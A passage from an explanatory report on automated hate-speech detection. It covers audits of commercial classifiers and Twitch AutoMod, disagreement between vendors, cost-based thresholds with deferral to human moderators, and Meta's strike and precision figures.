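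A different threshold would help in some cases. On ToxiGen, Perspective ranked the texts fairly well (AUC 0.83), so a lower threshold would have caught much more hate speech but also wrongly flagged more texts. On HateXplain, Google's AUC was 0.52, which is close to guessing, so no threshold would have worked. The team also had to combine each service's categories, such as "insult" and "identity attack", into one score. They used the highest relevant category score, which tends to produce more flags than any single category would.

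The audit reports few false positive rates for individual groups, but some are extreme. Google's service flagged 385 of ToxiGen's 400 statements about Jewish people, 200 of which were harmless, so it wrongly flagged at least 185. The audit puts the service's highest false positive rate for any group at 99%. OpenAI's AUC on ToxiGen was between 0.82 and 0.93 for all eight groups in the study, while Google's ranged from 0.76 for women down to 0.41 for disabled people. An AUC below 0.5 means harmless statements tended to score higher than hateful ones.

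Microsoft's service tended to miss hate speech against Asian and Latino people. The same group can be affected both by missed hate speech and by wrongly flagged harmless statements. Most of the services missed much of the hate speech against disabled people in the SBIC dataset, and Google's service flagged nearly every harmless statement about them in the ToxiGen dataset.

### The words behind the errors

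To isolate the effect of a group's name, the researchers replaced 34 words with counterparts from dominant groups, such as "gay" with "straight", in nearly 35,000 sentences. Averaged over the five services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The swap changed scores most for words referring to LGBTQIA+ people, and "gay" raised scores by an average of 0.24. Words for Latino people mostly lowered the score. OpenAI's service showed the smallest differences overall.

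The team also estimated how much each word in a misclassified text contributed to its score, using a method called SHAP. It hides words in different combinations and records how the score changes. Suppose a two-word text, "gay rights", gets these scores:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| "gay" | 0.5 |
| "rights" | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.6 |

Adding "gay" raises the score by 0.4 when "rights" is hidden and by 0.5 when it is visible, so its contribution is the average, 0.45. The contribution of "rights" is the average of 0 and 0.1, or 0.05. The two contributions add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.6. Longer texts have far more combinations of hidden and visible words, and this analysis took two weeks of continuous queries for two of the services.

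Group names were among the words that contributed most to wrong flags. For OpenAI's service on ToxiGen, the top five words were "gay", "kill", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians". For Google's, 26 of the top 50 were group names. In hateful texts that the services missed, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" lowered the score. The analysis covered only errors, so it can't show how often the same words contributed to correct decisions. The swapped sentences are better evidence that a group's name raises the score by itself.

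Two of the researchers then read 928 of the wrongly flagged texts and sorted them by type:

| Type of text | Amazon | OpenAI | Google | Microsoft | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | 20% | 15% | 18% | 27% | 6% |
| Description of a hateful topic | 16% | 12% | 35% | 9% | 16% |
| Counterspeech | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| Reclaimed language | 6% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
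| Hateful after all | 3% | 10% | 3% | 2% | 13% |
| Unclear | 10% | 13% | 17% | 9% | 11% |

The remaining texts included harmless uses of slurs and posts in dialect. On a second reading, nearly a quarter of the texts counted as Perspective's false positives were hateful or unclear, so its actual false positive rate was probably somewhat lower than the published one. The percentages are shares of the wrong flags and don't measure how often a service flags each type of text. Counterspeech makes up only 6% to 9% of the wrong flags, but those flags could still cover most of the counterspeech in the datasets.

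### Twitch's AutoMod

Auditing a platform is harder than auditing a commercial service because hateful test messages could reach real users. Auditors can avoid this on Twitch, a live video site, because anyone can open a stream that outsiders won't find. Streamers can turn on AutoMod, which uses machine learning to hold back chat messages until the streamer or a moderator allows or rejects them.

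*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* tested more than 107,000 comments on Twitch in December 2024 and January 2025, using three bots. One posted messages, pausing to stay within Twitch's rate limit. Another read the chat as a viewer would and recorded which messages appeared. The third received Twitch's notices about held messages, with the reason for each. Twitch kept banning the bots, so the researchers had to create about 30 accounts. Some messages, mostly ones with severe slurs, appeared in neither the chat nor the notices, apparently because Twitch had removed them before they reached AutoMod.

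With all four filters for discrimination at the strictest setting, the results were:

| Dataset | Harmless messages blocked | Hateful messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 9% | 81% |
| DynaHate | 41% | 59% |
| ToxiGen | 2% | 93% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 3% | 94% |
| All four | 16% | 78% |

DynaHate contains texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. AutoMod blocked 41% of the hateful ones and 41% of the harmless ones, so on this dataset it did no better than chance. On SBIC, the researchers counted a post as hateful only if every annotator found it offensive, so some of the 9% of "harmless" posts that AutoMod blocked were ones that some annotators had found offensive.

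Making AutoMod's setting stricter made little difference. On the Implicit Hate Corpus, it caught 5.3% of the hateful messages at the mildest active setting and 6.4% at the strictest. It mainly reacted to slurs. The researchers took 110 hateful messages that AutoMod had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110.

AutoMod also seemed to filter each message without regard to the ones around it. It blocked the same 35 of 100 hateful messages whether the team posted them in a row or alternated them with harmless ones.

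Twitch's rules allow some otherwise forbidden words when a user clearly means them in an empowering or affectionate way. To test whether Twitch's automated moderation tool, AutoMod, makes this exception, researchers chose 20 sensitive phrases by hand and had GPT-4o write harmless sentences containing them. One sentence was "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of the sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest.

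These figures are consistent with a false positive rate of only 2% on ToxiGen, because few harmless messages contain such phrases. If 1% of harmless messages do, and AutoMod blocks 90% of those and 0.5% of the rest, then out of 100,000 harmless messages it would block 900 of the 1,000 with a sensitive phrase and 495 of the other 99,000, a total of 1,395, or 1.4%. The same filter would block 18.4% of harmless messages on a channel about LGBTQ life, where perhaps 20% of them contain such a phrase.

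The 89.5% covers only phrases the researchers picked because they seemed likely to cause trouble, so it doesn't estimate the rate for every harmless use of a sensitive word. A language model wrote the sentences, and real viewers write differently. Still, the test shows that messages often get blocked even when their wording is clearly friendly.

Hateful users can get around the filter more easily than harmless ones. In another test, AutoMod blocked every message with one of 50 offensive phrases, but only 22% when the offensive word had a space inside it and 4% when asterisks replaced some of its letters. Someone who wants to insult others has more reason to learn these tricks than a viewer who writes a friendly message and has no reason to expect a block.

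### What Twitter removed

An audit of real posts avoids the problem of unrealistic test texts. In their 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues checked which of the 540,000 labelled tweets from one day in September 2022 were still online five months later. This tests the whole moderation process, including user reports and human decisions as well as the software.

About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Hateful tweets were only about 2.6 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than other tweets, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 29 points for scams and 17 points for adult content. Violent hate speech was no more likely to disappear than other hate speech. Twitter had suspended only 8.4% of the users who had posted hateful tweets.

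The study can't show how many harmless tweets Twitter removed by mistake, because an outsider can't distinguish those removals from tweets that users deleted themselves or that vanished when an account closed. Even a very low rate of wrongful removal could matter, because only 0.29% of the tweets were hateful. Of a million tweets, 2,900 would be hateful, and a difference of 2.6 percentage points in their removal rate amounts to about 75 extra removals. If Twitter wrongly removed one in 1,000 of the harmless tweets, it would remove nearly 1,000.

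### Seven systems and the same sentences

Even if every system made the same number of errors, those errors could affect different people. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) measured how much systems disagree about identical text. They tested two dedicated moderation services (OpenAI's and Mistral's), four general language models, and Perspective.

Each hateful test sentence combines "all" or "some", the name of one of 125 groups and an insult, and most end with a call to exclude or harm the group. These combinations produce 7,668 hateful sentences for each group, and friendly and neutral sentences bring the total to more than 1.3 million. Since only the group changes, a difference in scores between groups can't come from the rest of the sentence.

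The average hate score over all the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. The differences also depended on the group:

| System | Hateful sentences about "woke people" | Hateful sentences about Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 |
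| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's service gave the lowest average score for "woke people" and the second highest for Christians. A definition of hate speech that covers religion but not political views would explain this, so not every gap is an error.

Differences in scores also exaggerate how much the systems disagree, because they use different scales. Perspective measures toxicity, and its scores are not calibrated to how often hate speech occurs. Two systems may both flag a text even if one gives it 0.6 and the other 0.9.

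Fasching and Lelkes also estimated each system's threshold by comparing its scores with its yes-or-no verdicts, except for Perspective, which gives no verdicts. OpenAI's service appeared to flag texts from a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's from about 0.63. The general language models had no fixed threshold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o flagged nearly every hateful sentence that contained certain slurs, even at very low scores, but flagged sentences about other groups only at higher scores. A website that asks such a model for a verdict is in effect using thresholds that it did not choose and that differ between groups.

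Most systems gave friendly sentences without slurs an average score below 0.02. Perspective and Mistral's service averaged about 0.1, partly because they gave high scores to praise for groups such as white nationalists. Whether such praise is harmless is debatable.

The systems disagreed much more about friendly sentences that contained a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, average scores ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.02 to 0.14 for OpenAI's service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the slur as harmful in any context, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the friendly wording.

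The study's artificial sentences are a weakness, since people rarely write this way and real posts contain more clues. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones may agree more. Even so, the artificial wording alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

### When the flag depends on the vendor

The same post from a harmless user can therefore pass on one website and lead to a sanction on another, even if both have the same written rule. The user usually can't find out which system a website uses. Someone who rewords posts after a wrong flag may learn to avoid one vendor's errors and then run into another's.

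Verdicts can also change on a single website when it switches vendors. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026. In 2021, Perspective processed 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times had built it into their comment sections. Websites that still depend on it need a replacement and a new threshold. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, so an operator could run a new system on the same texts and see which verdicts change.

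In their November 2026 audit of reclaimed slurs, discussed earlier, Chance and Chang conclude that whether a reclaimed post gets through depends more on the vendor than on the stated policy. The systems' agreement with community members ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

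One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post. Like Qwen3Guard, it is a filter for requests to chatbots, so the test was outside its purpose.

Some of these systems are easier to correct than others. Google's ShieldGemma takes its policy from the prompt, so Chance and Chang could add a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but Chance and Chang attribute this to lower scores in general and warn that the system would also miss more real abuse. They could not adjust WildGuard or Meta's LlamaGuard 3 in this way. If either of those two wrongly flags users, its operator may have to retrain or replace it.

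Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to reduce the differences between groups. A majority vote would make decisions about a user depend less on one vendor, but it wouldn't remove errors that the vendors share. For example, all five commercial services in the 2024 tests gave higher scores to sentences about LGBTQIA+ people.

### How often researchers check for bias

Outside audits matter more because most published studies of hate speech detection do not fully report testing for fairness or bias. Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy reviewed 56 peer-reviewed studies from 2017 to 2025 and rated each on ten quality criteria. According to Vergani's summary in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026), only 20 of the studies (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, while 44.6% reported on computing costs and 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate speech.

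The 35.7% counts studies that reported a full fairness evaluation, so it doesn't show how many detectors are biased. Some of the other 36 studies may have included a partial evaluation, and a full one can still find serious bias. The review covers research papers, so it can't show what companies test in private. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely as earlier ones to include a fairness evaluation.

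## What a wrong decision costs and when a person should decide

The cost formula turns the cost ratio between two kinds of error into a decision threshold, but someone first has to choose that ratio based on whom each error harms and how badly. The formula also assumes that the software decides every post alone. If it can pass doubtful posts to a moderator, it needs two thresholds instead of one.

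### Who bears the cost of a wrong flag

A platform may restrict a wrongly flagged user's speech by showing the post to fewer people, deleting it or suspending the account. A suspension can also cut off income. In Santa Monica Daily Press' *How One LA Small Business Defeated Meta's Algorithm* (2026), a business owner describes getting an account back 155 days after an automated ban. That ban may not have involved hate speech, but users can't earn money from a suspended account, whatever the reason for the suspension.

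The legal risk depends on the country. Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* that German law punishes incitement, insult and defamation with fines and prison sentences, and that courts apply it. A platform that reported flagged posts to the police could expose a wrongly flagged user to an investigation. Damage to reputation is harder to document. Few people notice when a platform ranks a post lower, but followers who learn that it suspended a user for hate speech may believe the accusation.

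These losses affect some groups more than others. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research in which political conservatives, transgender people and African Americans had posts and accounts removed more often than other users, though the removals counted include justified ones. The injustice is clearer in *Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024), which reports that toxicity scores do not reliably separate racist remarks from posts in which people recount racist remarks made to them. Moderation that relies on such scores therefore often penalises the people it should protect.

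### Who bears the cost of missed hate speech

Most of the harm from a missed post falls on the people it attacks. Munzert and colleagues cite research on psychological harm and stress among victims, and on hate speech encouraging offline crimes. Lammerts (2022), in *Value-Sensitive Rejection of Machine Learning Predictions for Hate Speech Detection*, cites a study of German municipalities that found a connection between anti-refugee posts on Facebook and hate crimes against refugees.

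Missed hate speech can also suppress speech, because people who expect abuse may stop posting. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026), in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences*, describe this loss of participation as one side of the conflict over moderation. Those who stay have to deal with the abuse themselves. Shim and Jhaver (2026), in *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?*, surveyed 584 content creators about hateful comments. The creators thought deleting such comments was best for their safety, but that replying did the most to get their channels recommended. Deleting could therefore seem to reduce their audience, although this belief did not predict what they were willing to do.

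Both errors can hurt the platform. According to Theocharis and colleagues, too little moderation can alienate users, while overly aggressive moderation risks a backlash and accusations of bias. Losing users also reduces advertising income. But the platform's losses are a poor measure of anyone else's, because it may lose almost nothing when a wrongly flagged user gives up quietly or the target of an insult stops posting but keeps reading.

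### Which error is worse

A large platform is certain to flag some content wrongly and to miss some that it should flag. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, therefore argues that the useful questions are what error rates are reasonable and which kinds of error to prefer. The paper gives the example of a ban on advertisements for face masks early in the pandemic. Enforcement hit volunteers who were making masks, while some of the forbidden advertisements still got through.

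One argument for giving wrong flags more weight than missed posts is that the platform itself does the harm. When it misses a hateful post, the author does the harm, and the platform can still act later if someone reports the post. Readers can also block the author or answer back. A wrongly suspended user has none of these options and bears the loss alone. Similarly, under the Blackstone principle in criminal law, it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

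But that principle concerns prison, and most moderation penalties are much milder. A platform can restore a deleted post, but it can't undo someone's having read a threat. One missed hateful post may also reach thousands of people, some of whom see similar posts every day. This harm is easy to overlook, since people who leave a platform because of abuse don't file appeals.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the platform specifies the sanction. If it only ranks flagged posts lower, a wrong flag and a miss may be about equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5. If it suspends accounts, a wrong flag might be 19 times as bad as a miss, which gives a threshold of 0.95. The platform can use both thresholds with the same detector, so a post that scores 0.7 would be ranked lower but would not lead to a suspension.

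### A survey of 160 social media users

Few researchers have asked people to assign numerical values to these errors. Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues did so in *How do you feel?* (2023), with 160 paid participants, 24 of them in a pilot. The main survey showed each participant 40 tweets, half of them hateful, and what a fictional platform called SocialNet had decided about each. There were eight tweets for each of five outcomes: hateful and flagged, hateful and not flagged, harmless and flagged, harmless and not flagged, and deferred to a moderator.

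Participants first said whether they found the tweet hateful, then whether they agreed with SocialNet's decision and how strongly. Half of them answered on a magnitude estimation scale, which has no upper limit. If they disagreed twice as much with one decision as with the previous one, they were supposed to give a number twice as large. They practised by estimating the lengths of lines. A rating from 1 to 5 would not work because the threshold depends on ratios, and a 4 doesn't necessarily express twice as much disagreement as a 2.

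The researchers divided each participant's numbers by that person's largest number and multiplied by 100. They took the median for each tweet and averaged the eight medians for each outcome. The other half of the participants used a scale from 1 to 100 as a check. Positive values mean agreement:

| SocialNet's decision | Magnitude estimation | Scale from 1 to 100 | Consensus among participants, magnitude estimation (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
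|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a hateful post | 18.15 | 77.00 | 0.07 |
| Leaves a harmless post alone | 36.32 | 86.31 | 0.10 |
| Flags a harmless post | −16.69 | −51.00 | 0.39 |
| Leaves a hateful post alone | −28.08 | −62.43 | 0.92 |
| Defers to a moderator | −4.82 | −16.37 | −0.31 |

Participants minded a missed hateful post about 1.7 times as much as a wrongly flagged harmless one on the first scale, and about 1.2 times as much on the second. The 2023 paper reports these figures, but its text states the opposite, that users would rather put up with hate speech than see an innocent user punished, and it uses the Blackstone principle to explain this. Lammerts's thesis reports the same values and concludes that participants found undetected hate speech worse.

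The factor of 1.7 is still a weak basis for a platform's policy. SocialNet's only sanction was to rank a post lower in the feed, so the −16.69 reflects lost reach, not a deletion or a ban. The outcomes also involved different tweets. The missed hateful ones included a rape fantasy and a death wish, while the wrongly flagged ones included a remark about makeup and a question about a rabbit hole, so some of the difference may come from the tweets themselves. The value for deferral is the least certain, because participants agreed about it less than chance would predict.

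### Whose view the survey measures

The survey asked participants to imagine themselves only as readers. In the wrong-flag scenarios, they were users who had not seen a post because SocialNet had ranked it lower. The values therefore leave out the perspective of the flagged author, who has the most to lose, as well as those of moderators and the platform. The researchers did not specifically recruit members of attacked groups, although half of the participants were women and many of the hateful tweets insulted women.

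The sample was narrow too. Most participants lived in South Africa or Poland, and almost all were between 20 and 30 years old. Lammerts found few significant differences between demographic groups, but the groups were too small to support firm conclusions.

In 2019, Munzert and colleagues had 2,622 Germans and Americans judge 20,976 invented posts. Deleting hateful posts was popular, but there was no broad support for permanent bans, dismissal from work or prison, even in extreme cases. People who consider a permanent ban too harsh for someone who wrote an extremely hateful post would presumably object much more to banning someone flagged by mistake.

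Theocharis and colleagues showed 13,475 people in ten countries a post that called for punishing "filthy animals". Overall, 72.4% wanted the platform to delete the post or suspend its author, and the share ranged from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France. In every country, people who put protection from harm above free speech were more likely to want this. A single weighting of wrongful removals against missed hate speech would therefore suit some users and countries much better than others.

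Support also depends on how doubtful the case is. *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023) asked about offensive search results in general. Respondents split almost evenly over removing them, 43% to 41%, but 85% supported warning users.

None of these three surveys asked how many wrong flags people would accept to catch more hate speech. The small 2023 survey remains the most direct evidence on that question.

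### The reject option

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) defines a reject option as the software's ability to leave a case undecided when the risk of error is too great. In moderation, a person then decides the case.

To find out when this is worthwhile, let p be the calibrated probability that a post is hateful. V_TP is the value of correctly flagging a hateful post, V_FP the value of flagging a harmless one, and V_R the value of deferring to a person. Flagging has an expected value of p × V_TP + (1 − p) × V_FP, and it is at least as good as deferring when

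p × V_TP + (1 − p) × V_FP ≥ V_R

Solving for p gives the threshold for an automatic flag:

p ≥ (V_R − V_FP) / (V_TP − V_FP)

If deferral has zero value and a wrong flag is g times as bad as a correct flag is good, then V_FP = −g × V_TP, and the threshold becomes g / (g + 1). *On the Value of ML Models* (Casati, Noël and Yang, 2021) derives this result for classifiers in general.

Leaving a post alone needs a threshold of its own. With V_TN for correctly leaving a harmless post alone and V_FN for missing a hateful one, the software should do this without asking anyone when

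1 − p ≥ (V_R − V_FN) / (V_TN − V_FN)

The survey's values give a surprising result:

threshold for flagging = (−4.82 + 16.69) / (18.15 + 16.69) = 0.34

threshold for leaving alone = (−4.82 + 28.08) / (36.32 + 28.08) = 0.36

Flagging a post therefore has a higher expected value than deferring to a person whenever the post is at least 34% likely to be hateful, and leaving it alone has a higher expected value than deferring whenever it is at least 36% likely to be harmless. Every post meets at least one of these conditions, so the software never defers. Even for a post that is equally likely to be hateful or harmless, leaving it alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 36.32 − 0.5 × 28.08 = 4.12, compared with −4.82 for deferral.

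This comparison is unfair to moderators. Participants gave high values to correct decisions by the software, but the value for deferral reflects mainly the wait of up to 24 hours, during which the post stays visible. It gives no credit for the correct decision that the moderator may then make. Lammerts and colleagues also tried setting the value of correct decisions to zero, on the grounds that users expect them and that preventing harm matters more. The thresholds then become:

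flag if p ≥ (−4.82 + 16.69) / 16.69 = 0.71

leave alone if 1 − p ≥ (−4.82 + 28.08) / 28.08 = 0.83, so if p ≤ 0.17

Posts between 0.17 and 0.71 go to a person. In the earlier example of 1,000 scored posts, these are the 200 posts with scores of 0.40 and 0.60:

| Rule | Harmless flagged | Hateful missed | Posts for moderators | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single threshold, no moderators | 118 | 30 | 0 | 2,812 |
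| Two thresholds, moderators always right | 18 | 30 | 200 | 2,107 |

Each cost is the sum, over all posts, of the survey's values for wrong and deferred decisions. Deferring decisions to a person keeps 100 harmless users from being flagged without letting any more hate speech through, but a person has to read a fifth of the posts.

Many platforms could not afford that. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of systems that combine people and software, notes that the cost of deferral is sometimes impossible to determine. An operator can more easily set the share of cases that the software must decide itself. If the moderators in the example could read only 100 posts, they should take those scored 0.40, because the better automatic decision on those posts costs 10.0 per post on average, compared with 6.7 for posts scored 0.60.

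### Deferral on unfamiliar posts

Lammerts and colleagues tested the reject option on three detectors: logistic regression on short character sequences, a convolutional neural network (CNN) and DistilBERT. They trained all three on one collection of tweets, then tested them on other tweets from the same collection and on tweets from a different source. They applied the same confidence threshold to "hateful" and "harmless" verdicts, and looked for the threshold that gave the best total.

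With the survey's full values, the detectors decided everything themselves, except that logistic regression deferred 4% of the unfamiliar tweets. With correct decisions valued at zero, the best thresholds were much higher:

| Detector | Familiar: threshold | Familiar: deferred | Unfamiliar: threshold | Unfamiliar: deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.83 | 32% | 0.999 | 99.1% |
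| DistilBERT | 0.79 | 20% | 0.97 | 99.6% |
| CNN | 0.82 | 30% | 0.96 | 98.0% |

On the familiar tweets, deferring 20% to 32% to people raised the accuracy of the remaining decisions from about 85% to between 92% and 93%. On the unfamiliar ones, the detectors made so many confident mistakes that the best policy was to have people decide almost all of them. Calibrating the two neural networks with temperature scaling did not prevent these mistakes. A platform that set its threshold at 0.8 on familiar posts and then moved to a new community would let the software decide far too many cases.

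### Choosing a detector by value

The researchers also compared the detectors by total value instead of accuracy. With correct decisions valued at zero, the CNN ranked first on both sets of tweets, although it had the lowest accuracy on both. In Lammerts's earlier thesis, which used the same survey values, the CNN ranked last on both sets when each detector used its best threshold, so the ranking of the three detectors is evidently not stable.

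The measure also favours bad detectors. It adds 11.87 points for every deferred post that the detector would have wrongly flagged, and subtracts 4.82 for every deferred post that it would have judged correctly. Suppose two detectors each defer all of 100 harmless posts, and the first would have wrongly flagged 40 of them and the second 20. People make every decision in both cases, so the detectors are equally useless, but the first scores about 186 points and the second about −148. This doesn't change the best threshold for a given detector, but it distorts comparisons between detectors, especially on unfamiliar tweets, where they deferred nearly everything.

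Casati and colleagues use a simpler measure that avoids this problem. A correct decision counts 1, a deferred one 0 and a wrong one −w, where w is the penalty for an error. Their argument against choosing by accuracy holds without the survey. Suppose two calibrated detectors are each right about 80 of 100 posts, and w is 4, so the threshold is 0.8:

| Detector | Confidence | Decides itself | Right | Wrong | Value |
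|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.80 on all 100 posts | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80 − 4 × 20 = 0 |
| Second | 0.98 on 50 posts, 0.62 on 50 | 50 | 49 | 1 | 49 − 4 × 1 = 45 |

The two detectors are equally accurate and well calibrated, but only the second separates easy posts from hard ones. Using the first is no better than sending every post to a person. An operator with a team of moderators should therefore look at how a detector's confidence is distributed, which accuracy and F1 don't measure.

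### The limits of human review

Moderators have too little time. By the earlier estimate, catching 80% of the hate speech on Twitter would have meant reviewing 5.1 million English tweets a day. At 30 seconds per tweet, that would take about 5,300 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Constant exposure to abuse can also cause mental health problems, and Lammerts and colleagues acknowledge that their values leave out this harm.

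If posts stay visible while they wait for review, hateful ones keep spreading. *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) concludes that removal often comes too late to reduce how many people see illegal content. If the platform hides posts until a moderator has read them, users with harmless posts can't reach their audience in the meantime. Some groups may wait longer than others. For instance, a detector that often gives uncertain scores to African American English would send more of its speakers' posts to review.

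Human moderators make mistakes too, and experts disagree about hard cases. Techdirt's *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem* describes a session in which a conference of content moderation specialists judged eight cases and did not agree unanimously on any. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) warns that moderators may become more biased about what they read as they do more moderation. Software may be better on average. A Meta spokesperson said that the company's new AI tools made 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and found 10% more violations, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), a Chinese report based on a New York Times article. But these averages cover all violations, so they don't show whether software or people are better at judging counterspeech or reclaimed slurs.

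Human error changes which posts are worth deferring. Suppose that moderators get 10% of both hateful and harmless posts wrong, and that the survey's 4.82 covers only the wait. For a post scored 0.60, their mistakes add an expected cost of

0.1 × (0.6 × 28.08 + 0.4 × 16.69) = 2.35

Deferral then costs 7.17, more than the 6.68 for flagging the post. For a post scored 0.40, deferral costs 6.94 and the better automatic decision costs 10.0, so asking a person is still worthwhile. In the example, an error rate of one in ten halves the number of posts that moderators should read.

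The calculation assumes that moderators judge posts independently, but people who work with software tend to accept its output, a habit psychologists call automation bias. A moderator who sees a score of 0.70 next to an ambiguous joke may simply accept the score, in which case the platform has paid for a review that adds no independent judgment. The surveys and experiments above did not measure how strong this effect is in hate speech moderation. An operator could measure it by showing the score to only some moderators and comparing how often each group clears harmless posts.

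Even perfect moderators can correct only the errors that reach them. A reject option sends them posts that the software classifies with low confidence, but the software can give a high hate speech score to a reclaimed slur or a quotation in counterspeech. If such a post scores 0.97, the system flags it automatically, and a person reviews it only if the user appeals.

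## Wrongful removals and bans, and how they are corrected

A platform that removes a flagged post, or shows it to fewer people, may also record a strike against the account. Strikes add up, so a harmless user can lose their account after a series of wrong decisions about individual posts.

### From a removed post to a disabled account

When Meta removes a post from Facebook or Instagram, it considers the post's severity, context and age in deciding whether to add a strike. For most violations, according to Meta's *Counting strikes*, it adds no strike if the post is more than 90 days old. If it removes several posts at once without sending a notice for each, it may count them as one strike. All strikes expire after a year.

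On Facebook, the strikes lead to these restrictions for most violations, as set out in Meta's *Restricting accounts*:

| Strikes | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning only |
| 2 to 6 | No access to some features, such as posting in groups, for a limited time |
| 7 | No posting or commenting for 1 day |
| 8 | No posting or commenting for 3 days |
| 9 | No posting or commenting for 7 days |
| 10 or more | No posting or commenting for 30 days |

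Meta disables accounts that keep breaking the rules after repeated warnings and restrictions, but it does not say how many strikes this takes. Severe violations bring extra restrictions from the first strike, and Meta may disable an account immediately for the worst, such as child sexual exploitation. Meta does not include hateful conduct in its examples of severe violations, so the table presumably applies to it. If pages or groups repeatedly break the rules, Meta can also stop recommending them and show their posts to fewer people.

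In 2023, Meta raised the number of strikes needed for a penalty, as described in its *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System* (2023). Its civil rights auditors and the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its moderation decisions, had pressed for more proportionate penalties.

Meta's strikes expire after one year, which keeps frequent posters from accumulating false strikes indefinitely but helps little if the system keeps misclassifying their posts. Suppose someone posts 1,000 harmless comments a year and every wrong removal adds a strike. If Meta wrongly removes 0.1% of the comments, the chance of reaching seven strikes within the year is below 1 in 10,000. If the person writes counterspeech and the rate is 1%, the chance is 87%. Successful appeals against half of those removals would lower it to 24%, because Meta cancels the strike and the restriction when it finds that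 a post followed the rules.

Users can also remove a first strike for a non-severe violation by taking a short course on the rule. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), at least 80% of the people who started the course during three months of that year finished it, and Meta removed over two million strikes. Nearly half of those who answered a question about the rule said they had not known it. But a wrongly flagged user may find the course easier than an appeal, and if they take it instead, Meta removes the strike without recording a mistake.

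### Meta's higher thresholds since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta decided to accept more missed violations in return for fewer wrong removals. It had been removing millions of pieces of content a day, and estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes while it worked on them, and gave other classifiers more information. It also raised the thresholds for automated removal and required several layers of review for some removals. For less severe violations, it began to rely more on users' reports instead of searching for such posts itself.

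By Meta's count, mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025 and were down by more than 75% by the summer. But as Social Media Today objected, mistakes can fall without removals becoming more reliable. If a platform removes 100 posts and gets 16 wrong, then removes 50 and gets eight wrong, it has halved its mistakes with no change in precision. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals, including those of hateful and bullying posts, did fall by as much as 50%. Meta had also loosened its hate speech rules, as Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out, so some posts it would once have removed correctly were now allowed.

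Precision is a better measure, and Meta has published it since late 2025. Meta estimates it by having people label a sample of removals. Two people may check the same case, with a third to break ties. Meta acknowledges that the labels are sometimes wrong and that the measure covers most but not all enforcement actions. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for that quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026. That is probably an improvement on the 80% to 90% implied by the December 2024 estimate, but a much smaller one than "down by more than 75%" suggests.

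Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses a setback in late 2025, when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period".

In the third quarter of 2025, about one in ten of Meta's removals was wrong, but these wrong removals made up less than 0.1% of all the content people posted. Since nearly all content is harmless, the second figure is close to the false positive rate. According to Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, there were about 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together, that is more than half a million wrong removals a day.

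These figures cover all of Meta's rules together, so they don't give the error rate for hate speech. The counts of false positives and the precision figures imply at least 490 million removals in that quarter. Meta removed 3.4 million posts for hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, according to EMARKETER. If the number was similar in the third quarter, hateful conduct accounted for less than 1% of removals. Even if all of those removals were wrong, including them would lower overall precision by less than one percentage point.

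### What happened to hateful content

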